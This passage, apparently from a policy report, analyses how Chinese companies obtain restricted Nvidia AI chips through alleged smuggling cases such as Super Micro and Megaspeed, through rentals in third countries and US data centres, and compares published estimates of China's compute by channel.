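Super Micro Computer is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the company with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, according to *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (Freifeld, 2026). The defendants include co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw and contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun.

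Prosecutors allege that the servers contained H200 and B200 chips and went to a shell buyer in Southeast Asia, then to customers in China (Patel 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged conspirators got past inspections by setting out non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that was already in China or on its way there. They also report that one of the defendants posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

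In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts. They included conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the country, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The fourth count was obstruction of justice, according to Patel. Constantin (2026) reports in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Liaw denies the charges. Patel adds that Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 because his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena (a demand for evidence, not an accusation against the company) that might matter to the defence.

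Sun's plea establishes his own guilt but not that Liaw took part, though Sun could testify against him. The plea also does not establish that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China, since that is the value prosecutors attach to the alleged conspiracy.

If the allegations are true, people inside or close to the server maker knew what was happening and helped to hide it, so the company's distance from the end customer was not the problem. Better information about customers would not have stopped these people, because they were among those who would have received it.

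Some of the chips have since become easier to get legally. The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips* notes that President Trump has cleared sales of the H200, which his officials say smugglers are moving. The B200 is still off limits.

### Megaspeed and Nvidia

Megaspeed International is a cloud company in Singapore that was an Nvidia partner. US officials suspect it of passing billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to China, though the joint statement includes no figure for the company.

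The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says Huang left the company in August 2025.

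AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that Singapore is investigating Megaspeed, a company linked to Nvidia, after the US blacklisted it.

Also on 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, a trade blacklist of foreign companies that need a licence to receive US goods. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reports that the licence requirement covers every item under the export regulations and that BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

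BIS added the companies to the Entity List because of a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion. That is a lower standard than a conviction would require, and the listing is not a finding that Megaspeed diverted chips. By the time of the listing, the US investigation had led to no announced charges against Megaspeed. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November that his government was still examining whether the company had broken Singaporean law. It had investigated Alice Huang and released her because there was "no basis for further prosecution".

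Megaspeed says it does lawful business and complies with US export controls. It also says, in CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026), that it has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors and check its compliance independently. Nvidia has responded by forming an export control committee to oversee compliance and national security risks, according to AsiaOne's *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

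Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked in a television interview whether Nvidia had made a robust effort to avoid selling to "obviously pass-through shell companies". According to the joint statement, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after investigators asked for its records. That was still 17 months before the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed. The affair is not evidence that Jensen Huang knew of any diversion, but it does make it harder to treat Megaspeed as an obscure buyer several layers down a sales chain.

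Bessent also complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to act. Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into Nvidia's influence on the department's investigation, but the administration's wish to avoid raising tensions with Beijing may also explain the delay. Reuters found that, for this reason, it was holding off on adding more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. Before Megaspeed, the department had added no one to the list since October 2025. An exporter therefore learns little from a buyer's absence from the list.

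### Diversion or rental

Officials suspect Megaspeed of selling remote access to Chinese companies as well as diverting chips, as McQue (2026) reports in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*. The Next Web, drawing on documents that Bloomberg reviewed, reports that the Chinese internet company Alibaba reaches Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed. Alibaba does this using a Singaporean shell company, which is controlled by a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns. Neither company commented. Tan Ai Leng's *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, one of the blacklisted companies, ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor.

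On that account the chips stay in Malaysia, and renting them out was generally lawful before the November rule. Whether Megaspeed broke the law therefore depends on where its chips are and whom it answers to:

| Where the chips are | Who controls Megaspeed | Legal position before November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China, without a licence | Anyone | Diversion |
| Malaysia, rented to a Chinese company | Independent owners | Generally lawful |
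| Malaysia, rented to anyone | A parent company headquartered in China | Unlicensed export, although the chips never reached China |

A company can openly rent out most of its servers and send the rest to China, so whether chips are diverted may differ from one batch to the next. The lawful rental business would give the company a good reason to order large numbers of chips. Chinese customers on its books would not prove diversion either, because they could simply be renting servers.

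Megaspeed's census could help settle where the chips are. If all of them are in their racks and working, the suspicion of diversion becomes much weaker. The auditors would need to switch the machines on, because the Super Micro case involved replica servers. Even then, a count would not show who has been using the chips or who controls the company.

### What limits smuggling

Practical obstacles to smuggling matter more for a large training cluster than for a few racks. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. If these were eight-chip H100 servers, they would hold about 7,300 chips, weigh about 120 tonnes and draw up to about 9 megawatts before cooling.

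That is far too much for suitcases but only slightly more than the roughly 100 tonnes a large cargo plane can carry. The alleged Super Micro scheme was bigger: at $300,000 to $500,000 per server, $2.5 billion buys 5,000 to 8,300 servers, which weigh at least 650 tonnes. Bulk makes smuggling easier to notice, but evidently not enough to deter people from trying it on this scale.

The same servers would need more than 50 megawatts of power, which is a serious requirement but mainly an ordinary construction problem for the data centre's builder. Once the chips are in China, the operator does not have to hide its electricity use from the US government the way a smuggler has to hide a shipment.

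Maintenance is a more lasting difficulty. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs or GPU memory caused about 220 of them. At that rate, a cluster of 7,300 chips would have about 660 such faults a year. Not every fault destroys a chip, but the owner needs spare parts and people who can repair the machines.

Nvidia has argued that building data centres from smuggled products makes no technical or economic sense, because it services and supports only authorised ones. The argument has some merit, but Nvidia also has an interest in making smuggling look futile. Nvidia's basic software is free to download, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen were repairing banned Nvidia chips. Their repairs probably cost more and take longer than a warranty replacement, and they can't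 supply a design fix that only Nvidia has. But this repair trade suggests that many owners keep unsupported chips running.

A large cluster of identical machines is also hard to assemble from smuggled goods, which arrive in irregular lots, perhaps of different models. The chips in a training run work through each batch together, so a B200 given the same share as an H100 finishes in less than half the time and then sits idle. Engineers can give the faster chip more work, but this complicates the software. A large cluster also needs fast switches and cables to match. These problems matter much less for running finished models, where small groups of servers can work separately. Smuggled chips are therefore better suited to inference than to a very large training run, unless one supplier can deliver thousands of the same kind. The Super Micro charges describe a supply on that scale.

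Newer systems may be harder to use without the manufacturer's help. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 joins 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack that weighs about 1.4 tonnes and draws about 120 kilowatts. Nine eight-chip B200 servers hold the same number of chips and have a similar total weight and power draw, but the NVL72 concentrates the heat in one place, so the building needs liquid cooling. It also relies on thousands of internal cables working together. A leak or a bad connection can disable many more chips than a fault in one server.

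Little public evidence shows whether these difficulties keep such racks out of China. The published accounts of the Super Micro case concern servers with H200s and B200s, both of which are available in eight-chip machines. The B200 is a Blackwell chip, so a smuggler can obtain Blackwell chips without a rack-scale system. China has the engineering skill for such systems, since Huawei sells one that links 384 of its own AI chips across 16 racks. The obstacle is more likely to be a lack of spare parts and of detailed knowledge of Nvidia's design. A Chinese company that rents the same racks abroad needs neither, because the operator bought them openly and can call Nvidia when one fails.

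## How restricted companies rent computing power abroad

A Chinese company can rent chips abroad without a false end user or a replica server, because the operator can truthfully declare where the chips are going and keep them there. Shipping a controlled chip to China without a licence is illegal, but most rentals broke no US law before November 2026, because export law covered shipments of chips and generally not their use. Many of the companies involved have still kept quiet about their rentals.

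### Who buys, who hosts and who signs

A rental can involve an investor who pays for the servers, an operator who runs them, a landlord who owns the building and an agent who finds the customer. One company may fill several of these roles. Huang and Lin describe a Malaysian investor, Adam Ooi, who put $5 million into a fund that buys and leases out AI servers. The fund's manager first signed up customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia, then bought hundreds of Nvidia servers and installed them in a Malaysian data centre. Ooi recalled being told to "move fast before the rules tighten up".

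Some servers are in Southeast Asia because a Chinese company agreed in advance to rent them. Other rentals use capacity meant for other customers. In early 2025, a Beijing technology company took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data centre had set aside for an American cloud company.

Most of these contracts are private, but Datasection, a Japanese operator listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange, tells its shareholders about large orders. Its *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) gives the terms of a contract for 5,000 B200s in 625 servers at a planned centre in Osaka. The customer agreed to pay $135.3 million a year for three years, and Datasection can extend the contract for two more. The annual payment works out to about $3.09 per chip per hour, whether or not the customer uses the chip.

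The chips cost Datasection $272 million, according to MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection's Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025), which retells a Financial Times report. Two years of rent would cover that cost, not counting power, staff and interest.

A second contract, for a data centre in Sydney, shows how far an operator will adapt a cluster to its tenant. Datasection's *Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025) announces a one-off fee of $74 million for setting up a cluster "dedicated exclusively to the Customer", including its network and security design. This is much closer to leasing a whole building than to renting servers by the hour. The published terms do not specify who holds the administrator passwords.

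A customer can sign in its own name or through an agent or shell company. The operator may know who the customer is even when an intermediary signs. Datasection evidently knows, but has promised not to tell anyone else. The Malaysian data centre whose tenant flew in its data on hard drives also knew, because it had asked for the switch to a Malaysian entity, which both companies thought might attract less scrutiny.

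### INF Tech in Jakarta

INF Tech's rental is the simplest of the well-documented cases. The Shanghai company develops AI for finance and health. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who heads the AI institute at Fudan University.

The Wall Street Journal traced the chips from California to Jakarta, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes the same route. Nvidia sold them to Aivres, an American server maker, which sold 32 GB200 racks to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, for a total of 2,304 Blackwells, and they were in place in Jakarta by October 2025. Nvidia rates the Blackwells in these racks about a tenth faster than the B200s in ordinary eight-chip servers, so the 2,304 chips could train a model of DeepSeek-V3's size in about 16 days rather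 than 18.

Aivres found INF Tech as a tenant for the racks, and Indosat bought them once INF Tech had signed. Representatives of Fudan University reportedly took part in the negotiations, although INF Tech alone signed the contract.

Lawyers considered the deal legal. INF Tech, Indosat and Fudan were not on the Entity List, and the chips stayed in Indonesia. INF Tech said it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received shipments. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said his company treats American and Chinese customers alike and will support any that meet the regulations.

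The blacklisted company in this case is Inspur, a Chinese company that, according to PC Gamer, owns a third of the parent company of the seller, Aivres. The US government blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over claims that it had worked on supercomputers for the Chinese military. PC Gamer also wrongly says that the 2,300 chips "made their way to China", which shows how easily a rental can be misreported as smuggling.

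### Tencent and Datasection

Zuhair's *China's Tencent Gains Access to the "Banned" NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 AI Chips* quotes a Financial Times report that one customer had contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 Blackwells. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the customer was Tencent. Tan describes the deal more loosely, as $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Datasection has never named the customer, calling it only one of the world's largest cloud service providers. According to MEXC, Tencent responded that its use of cloud services is "both transparent and legal".

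The $1.2 billion is probably the sum of two contracts described in Datasection's notices, one in Osaka worth $406 million over three years and one in Sydney worth $800 million. In December 2025, Datasection and the customer changed the Sydney chips from B200s to B300s, a newer Blackwell model, and raised the price. The two contracts then totaled about $1.37 billion, including the setup fee.

The plan split the 15,000 chips between two sites, with 5,000 B200s in Osaka and 10,000 B300s in Sydney, nearly 8,000 kilometres away. Estimates of what Tencent could train on all 15,000 chips working together are therefore too high, unless it accepts the loss of efficiency from training across two continents.

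More importantly, the usual account treats these data centres as operating before they were ready. MEXC wrote in December 2025 that the Osaka site was running thousands of chips for Tencent. But Datasection was still finishing its first Japanese centre in May 2026, when it ordered 5,080 B300s for the site (Datasection 2026). w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026) places that centre in Inzai, near Tokyo, and lists another 5,000 B200s for Bangkok. It also reports that Datasection's software was already operating 20,180 GPUs in Japan, Australia and Thailand. That is hard to reconcile with Datasection's statement in August 2026 that full operation in all three countries was behind schedule.

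In the meantime, from September 2025, Datasection supplied the customer with computing power from servers owned by an overseas company that Datasection has not named. Its *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026) explains that the customer had asked for additional capacity early. The bill averaged $33.2 million a month in the first quarter of 2026. At the prices in the Osaka and Sydney contracts, that would pay for roughly 13,000 to 15,000 chips, or fewer if the customer paid extra for speed. The customer may well have been using about as many chips as the headlines reported, but the headlines did not mention the company that owned them.

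Datasection bought the computing power through Inno Japan and sold it to the customer through NowNaw Japan, the company that had set up Inno Japan. NowNaw is a private Tokyo company with share capital of ¥10 million (about $65,000), and one person owns 90% of it. It also helps operate and maintain Datasection's own data centres. There is no public evidence that NowNaw takes direction from the customer. If it did, the customer would have people with access to the machines, and renting would be harder to distinguish from possession.

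In August 2026, Datasection withdrew from the arrangement, backdating its exit to 1 April and citing only "various circumstances". NowNaw agreed to pay it $35 million, which the two companies based on the gross profit Datasection would have earned over the remaining 18 months. The payment equals about 6% of the rent for those 18 months at the early 2026 rate, and it suggests that the rental continues without Datasection. If so, the company that had to report to shareholders has left, and the remaining companies can keep the details private.

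### ByteDance, Alibaba and state-linked bodies

ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's leading AI developers, appear to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips rented in Southeast Asia, according to Tan. Much less is publicly known about their contracts than about INF Tech's or Datasection's. The best-documented arrangement is Alibaba's use of a shell company to rent computing power from Megaspeed in Malaysia.

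Lin Qingyuan, a Bernstein Research analyst quoted by MEXC, says renting abroad may be "the more attractive choice for Chinese tech groups" even when they can buy some Nvidia chips at home. The chips available abroad are better. A company that already trains in Malaysia would gain little speed by moving that work to H200s in China, though the move would protect it from a change in US policy.

| Customer | Chips and place | Owner of the chips | How the customer signs | Sum |
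|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | 2,304 Blackwells in Jakarta | Indosat | In its own name | About $100 million for the racks; rent not public |
| Reportedly Tencent | About 5,000 Blackwells planned in Japan and 10,000 in Sydney | Datasection | Through NowNaw | About $1.37 billion over three years |
| Reportedly Tencent | Number and country not public | An unnamed overseas company | Through NowNaw | $33.2 million a month in early 2026 |
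| Alibaba | Number not public; Malaysia | Megaspeed | Through a Singaporean shell company | Not public |
| An unnamed Chinese AI developer | About 300 servers in Malaysia | Not public | Through a Singaporean, then a Malaysian entity | Not public |

Tan counts at least eleven state-linked bodies that have also sought access to restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. They may not all have got it, and the amounts can be tiny. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon cloud account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. At $3 an hour, that pays for one chip for about a year, which is useful for a university project but far too little to train a frontier model. The number of state-linked customers is therefore a poor measure of how much computing power the Chinese state obtains this way.

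### How a lawful rental can hide an unlawful one

A rental could break US law even before November 2026 if the real user was a military body. US rules restrict support for military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction wherever the chips are. If a start-up with no military business leased a cluster and gave a military laboratory an account on it, the operator would see the same tenant, the same payments and much the same electricity use as before.

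Fudan's reported part in the Jakarta negotiations shows that an organisation can have an interest in a cluster without signing the contract for it. This isn't evidence of military use, or even that Fudan has used the chips. An operator can't tell from the name on the contract who will have accounts on the machines, so it has to ask if it wants to rule out military use. Even checking every login wouldn't catch a start-up that trained a model for lawful purposes and later gave a copy to a military laboratory.

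The restrictions on a company also depend on which list it is on. The Pentagon put Tencent on its list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military in January 2025, SecurityWeek reported, and Tencent said it would ask for reconsideration. That list restricts the Pentagon's own dealings with listed companies. It did not make it illegal for a Japanese operator to rent chips to Tencent.

Hidden ownership is the other risk. An operator with a Chinese parent company needs a licence to receive the chips, whoever its tenants are. Minority stakes and informal influence are harder to judge. MEXC reports that First Plus Financial Holdings, a Singaporean investor owned by a Chinese national, was financing Datasection through warrants, which are rights to buy new shares and could heavily dilute the other shareholders. First Plus intended to hold less than a third of the shares, and Datasection's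 chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, said First Plus had given up its voting rights to avoid scrutiny under Japan's foreign exchange law.

None of this makes Datasection a Chinese company. US chip rules are based on where a company's ultimate parent is headquartered, and First Plus is based in Singapore, so even a controlling stake by First Plus might not have made Datasection Chinese under those rules. Ishihara also said that the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved Datasection's use of the chips. A regulator worried about influence would have to look at financing and staffing as well as the parent company's headquarters.

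### Data centres inside the United States

A Chinese company can also rent chips that never leave the United States. American cloud companies sell to customers all over the world, and most of the largest data centres are in the United States. When a chip designer sells to a company operating there, the sale is not an export, even if the buyer is a foreign company's subsidiary. Tan notes that this leaves BIS with few tools to restrict remote access to chips in the United States. If the data centre were in a third country, BIS could have attached conditions to the chips' export licence.

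Tan thinks that Chinese companies prefer to rent in third countries, even though American data centres have plenty of the newest chips and are close to the manufacturer's engineers. He thinks the most likely reason is that the US government can more easily collect intelligence within its own borders. He adds that rentals inside the United States probably happen too, but much less is known about them. If the estimate that ByteDance will rent tens of thousands of Blackwells there is correct, these rentals will be far too large to ignore.

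US surveillance law reaches American cloud providers, so Chinese companies also have a reason to care who runs the data centre. A company that rents from an American provider's data centre in Malaysia may gain less privacy than the location suggests. Indosat and Datasection are not American, which may be part of their attraction. American suppliers still made the chips and much of their software, but they do not have day-to-day access to the machines.

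The US government also has more direct power over a data centre in Virginia than over one in Jakarta. It can give orders to a company under its jurisdiction and enforce them in its own courts. With an Indonesian operator, it may have to threaten future chip supplies or ask the Indonesian government for help. A Chinese company that fears losing access therefore has reason to prefer Jakarta, although the operator there has similar power to switch off the machines it rents.

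Data centres abroad and in the United States are partial substitutes for Chinese companies. Tan warns that if the United States restricted only rentals abroad, these companies would have an incentive to move their work to American data centres. That might suit US intelligence agencies, but it would not reduce the computing power available to Chinese developers.

### The August 2026 review and the response to the new rule

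In August 2026, BIS's enforcement staff began reviewing how Chinese AI companies get access to Nvidia chips overseas. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that they were drawing up one list of countries with black markets that send restricted chips into China and another of countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely. The second list was unusual work for an enforcement office because remote use was generally legal.

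A series of strong Chinese models prompted the review, in particular Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It scored nearly as high on benchmarks as the latest systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. A senior White House official then accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best chips and of using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. The official had not coordinated the statement with the Commerce Department, which had already shelved several draft rules, including one to curb chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. The review began a few days after the statement.

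The official's accusation combined smuggling with remote access, which the two lists were meant to separate. A country can belong on both lists, as Malaysia does, because it hosts large lawful rentals and US officials worry about chips being diverted from there. Separate lists would still help, because customs inspections can stop a shipment of servers but not remote use by a tenant in Shanghai.

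In November the government restricted both practices. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that data centres already serving restricted companies above the rule's threshold have 90 days from its start to get a licence. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, so they have until 17 February 2027. A tenant with INF Tech's 2,304 chips could complete about five training runs of DeepSeek-V3's size in that time, and would keep the resulting models even if its host then failed to get a licence.

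The first public responses have come mainly from the host countries. Singapore is assessing the effect on its data centres, and Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, writes that the crackdown could "snuff out the region's data centre boom". Malaysia announced on 12 November, a few days before BIS published the rule, that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of high-performance chips, according to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026). In 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry was still describing such matters as the data centres' own commercial decisions.

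The operators' losses depend on whether they can find other tenants. In 2025, Ishihara was confident that Datasection could find them. MEXC reports that the company can cancel its contracts if US rules tighten, and that in the worst case he expected to "stop the operation for, let's say, one week". Demand for Blackwells was strong, but about 90% of Datasection's sales in the year to March 2026 went through NowNaw, so losing that customer would have left the company with most of its sales to replace.

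Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the November rule to weaken demand for AI computing in existing and planned data centres across Southeast Asia, and to hit Malaysia hard. Many operators may be looking for new tenants in the same few months, whereas a single operator that lost its only Chinese customer could probably fill the space quickly.

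## How much computing power each channel supplies and what it buys

No government or cloud company publishes how much compute Chinese companies get through each channel, so researchers estimate it from company accounts, court papers, customs records and press reports. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, covers all the channels and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers only smuggling, and King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) covers rentals. Rogelberg reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft for data centres in the United States.

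| Channel | Best estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Date | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | Early 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Early 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | End of 2025 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | End of 2025 | Epoch AI |
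| Rentals in all countries | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million | Early 2026 | ChinaTalk |
| Rentals in all countries | 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million | May 2026 | King |
| ByteDance's rentals in the United States | 140,000 | 23,000 to 460,000 | End of 2026 (projected) | Center for Technology and Statecraft |

The last row converts the Center's figure of 60,000 top Blackwells (range 10,000 to 200,000) to H100 equivalents at 2.3 per chip.

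### Chips inside China

Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD are listed companies and report their sales. Nearly half of the 460,000 comes from the H20, which Nvidia designed for China and sold there until April 2025. Most of the rest comes from the A100, which was legal until October 2022, and from the A800 and H800, which Nvidia designed to stay within the first limits. The A100 figure is the least certain because Nvidia sold the same chip worldwide. ChinaTalk left out the H200s that Chinese companies had ordered but not yet received, so the total is now too low if many have arrived.

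How much computing power the H20 supplies also depends on the unit. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because each does about 15% as many operations per second as an H100. But when a model writes an answer, the chip often spends more time fetching weights from memory than calculating, and the H20's memory is about a fifth faster than the H100's. Those 1.5 million chips equal about 1.8 million H100s in memory speed, so China is better equipped to run models than the table suggests.

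For Chinese-made chips, by contrast, the number is more certain than the performance. Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C make up over three-quarters of the 904,000, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller companies supply the rest. The chip counts come mostly from company reports and are fairly reliable, though the data for some small makers ends in mid-2025. ChinaTalk is much less sure that the chips perform as advertised. If an Ascend achieves a smaller share of its peak rate than an Nvidia chip does, the 904,000 overstates what the chips' owners can train.

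Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much computing power has been smuggled into China. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers have diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undiscovered schemes. This gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells in a year, which gives a median of 700,000. A blend of the two gives 660,000.

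Both calculations depend on numbers nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters find about a quarter of diverted compute, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%. It based the central value partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the alleged 282,000, and no court has established either company's quantity. The Megaspeed figure is the difference between the 136,000 processors the company reportedly imported and the 86,000 Nvidia found at its sites. If the missing 50,000 turn up in Megaspeed's census, the alleged total falls by about two-fifths.

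ChinaTalk's lower estimate is not an independent check, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both drew on work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure of 140,000 smuggled chips from the CNAS working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), and Epoch AI borrowed its method of counting sellers from CNAS. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Super Micro indictment, so one more large case could change the total substantially.

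Customs records provide a more independent check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the whole difference were servers in the same mix as in the Super Micro case, it would come to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is a plausible share for one country if the total is several hundred thousand. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found only 50 diverted shipments, worth $13.4 million in all, in shipping documents that name the chips.

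The highest estimate comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, whose *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts this to as many as 1.5 million chips, which is about right if each chip uses a kilowatt and the rest of the server uses no power. When the power used by whole servers is counted, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s, or about 900,000 B200s, which have the computing power of 2 million H100s. Either figure is well above Epoch AI's median, though the SemiAnalysis estimate includes most of 2026.

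SemiAnalysis gets the 1.5 gigawatts from a commercial model that tracks chips from production to destination, so outsiders can't easily check it. The firm's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) adds some public evidence. China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China, but much of that gap exists because China lists the country where a server was made and Taiwan lists the country it sent the server to. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. The price is better evidence, since servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is what an eight-chip AI server costs. SemiAnalysis puts this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At the Super Micro ratio, that would be about 620,000 H100-equivalents, although lawful H200 shipments might account for some of it.

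### Chips that Chinese companies rent

King's lower figure of 670,000 adds up the rentals that journalists and companies have disclosed. Her upper figure starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the main American chip designers sold from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips leaves about 16 million, and also subtracting the chips that serve America's leading AI developers leaves 11 million. A closer look at the smaller buyers reduces this to 9 million. Chinese companies could rent all of that only if the cloud companies had no other customers. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower end if the press reports are accurate, but any deals that nobody has noticed would be missing from those reports.

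ChinaTalk tried to account for those deals. It gave each known project a range of possible sizes, added a multiplier for undiscovered ones, and repeatedly drew values at random by computer. The median estimate was 1.03 million. The multiplier is a guess, and the largest source of uncertainty is a single data centre in Johor that Oracle operates for ByteDance. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese customers, and none would answer.

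The million rented chips can't act as one machine because they are in many different places, which limits their use for large-scale training. The article also argues that latency, the delay in sending messages over a distance, probably prevents Chinese companies from using them for such training. That is a mistake, because the engineers' distance from the chips hardly matters for training.

About 13% of China's remote access comes from data centres in the United States, according to the Center for Technology and Statecraft, and ByteDance accounts for most of that. Applying that share to ChinaTalk's total gives 133,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, or about 58,000 top Blackwells, and leaves about 890,000 H100-equivalents in third countries. The US figure fits the Center's estimate for ByteDance well, although the two are for different dates and the Center's range is very wide.

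Rogelberg reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese spending on data-centre compute in the United States to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026, which suggests a larger American share. At the price Datasection paid for its B200s in Osaka, about $54,000 per chip, $20 billion would buy 370,000 chips, nearly twice the top of the Center's range. Some of the money may be for buildings or multi-year contracts, but 60,000 chips still looks low if SemiAnalysis is right.

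### How much rentals add

IAPS uses King's lower figure to argue that rentals could increase China's compute by about 60%. That implies a base without rentals of

$$\frac{670{,}000}{0.60} \approx 1.1\ \text{million H100-equivalents}$$

IAPS doesn't specify what is in the base. The other estimates suggest that it leaves out smuggled chips:

| Calculation | Result | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
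| 670,000 is 60% of the base (IAPS) | 1.1 million | Not stated |
| Almost 300,000 is a quarter of the base (Epoch AI) | 1.2 million | Chinese-made chips and legal imports |
| 904,000 + 460,000 (ChinaTalk) | 1.4 million | Chinese-made chips and legal imports |
| 904,000 + 460,000 + 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 1.8 million | All chips in China |

King's lower bound of 670,000 adds about 37% to the total for all chips in China, and ChinaTalk's 1.03 million adds 56%. The 60% figure is therefore higher than King's lower bound supports, but it could easily be right if there are many undisclosed rentals.

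An official Chinese figure falls within the same range. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second). If the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, as is usual in Chinese statistics, it equals about 1.6 million H100s.

In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino worked backwards from what Chinese developers would need to train their models and serve their users. He again arrived at about 2.8 million, without having seen the first result. He admits to a good deal of guesswork and says that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. The range around the first total, 1.8 to 4.8 million, is the sum of the four low estimates to the sum of the four high ones. All four are unlikely to be wrong by that much in the same direction, so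 the range would be too wide if each part of it were sound.

On these figures, smuggling and rentals supply about half of China's compute. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) puts the share at "almost half", while ChinaTalk's numbers give 52%, as do Epoch AI's and King's combined. But the total is small by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs alone equal almost 4 million H100s.

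### If one channel closes

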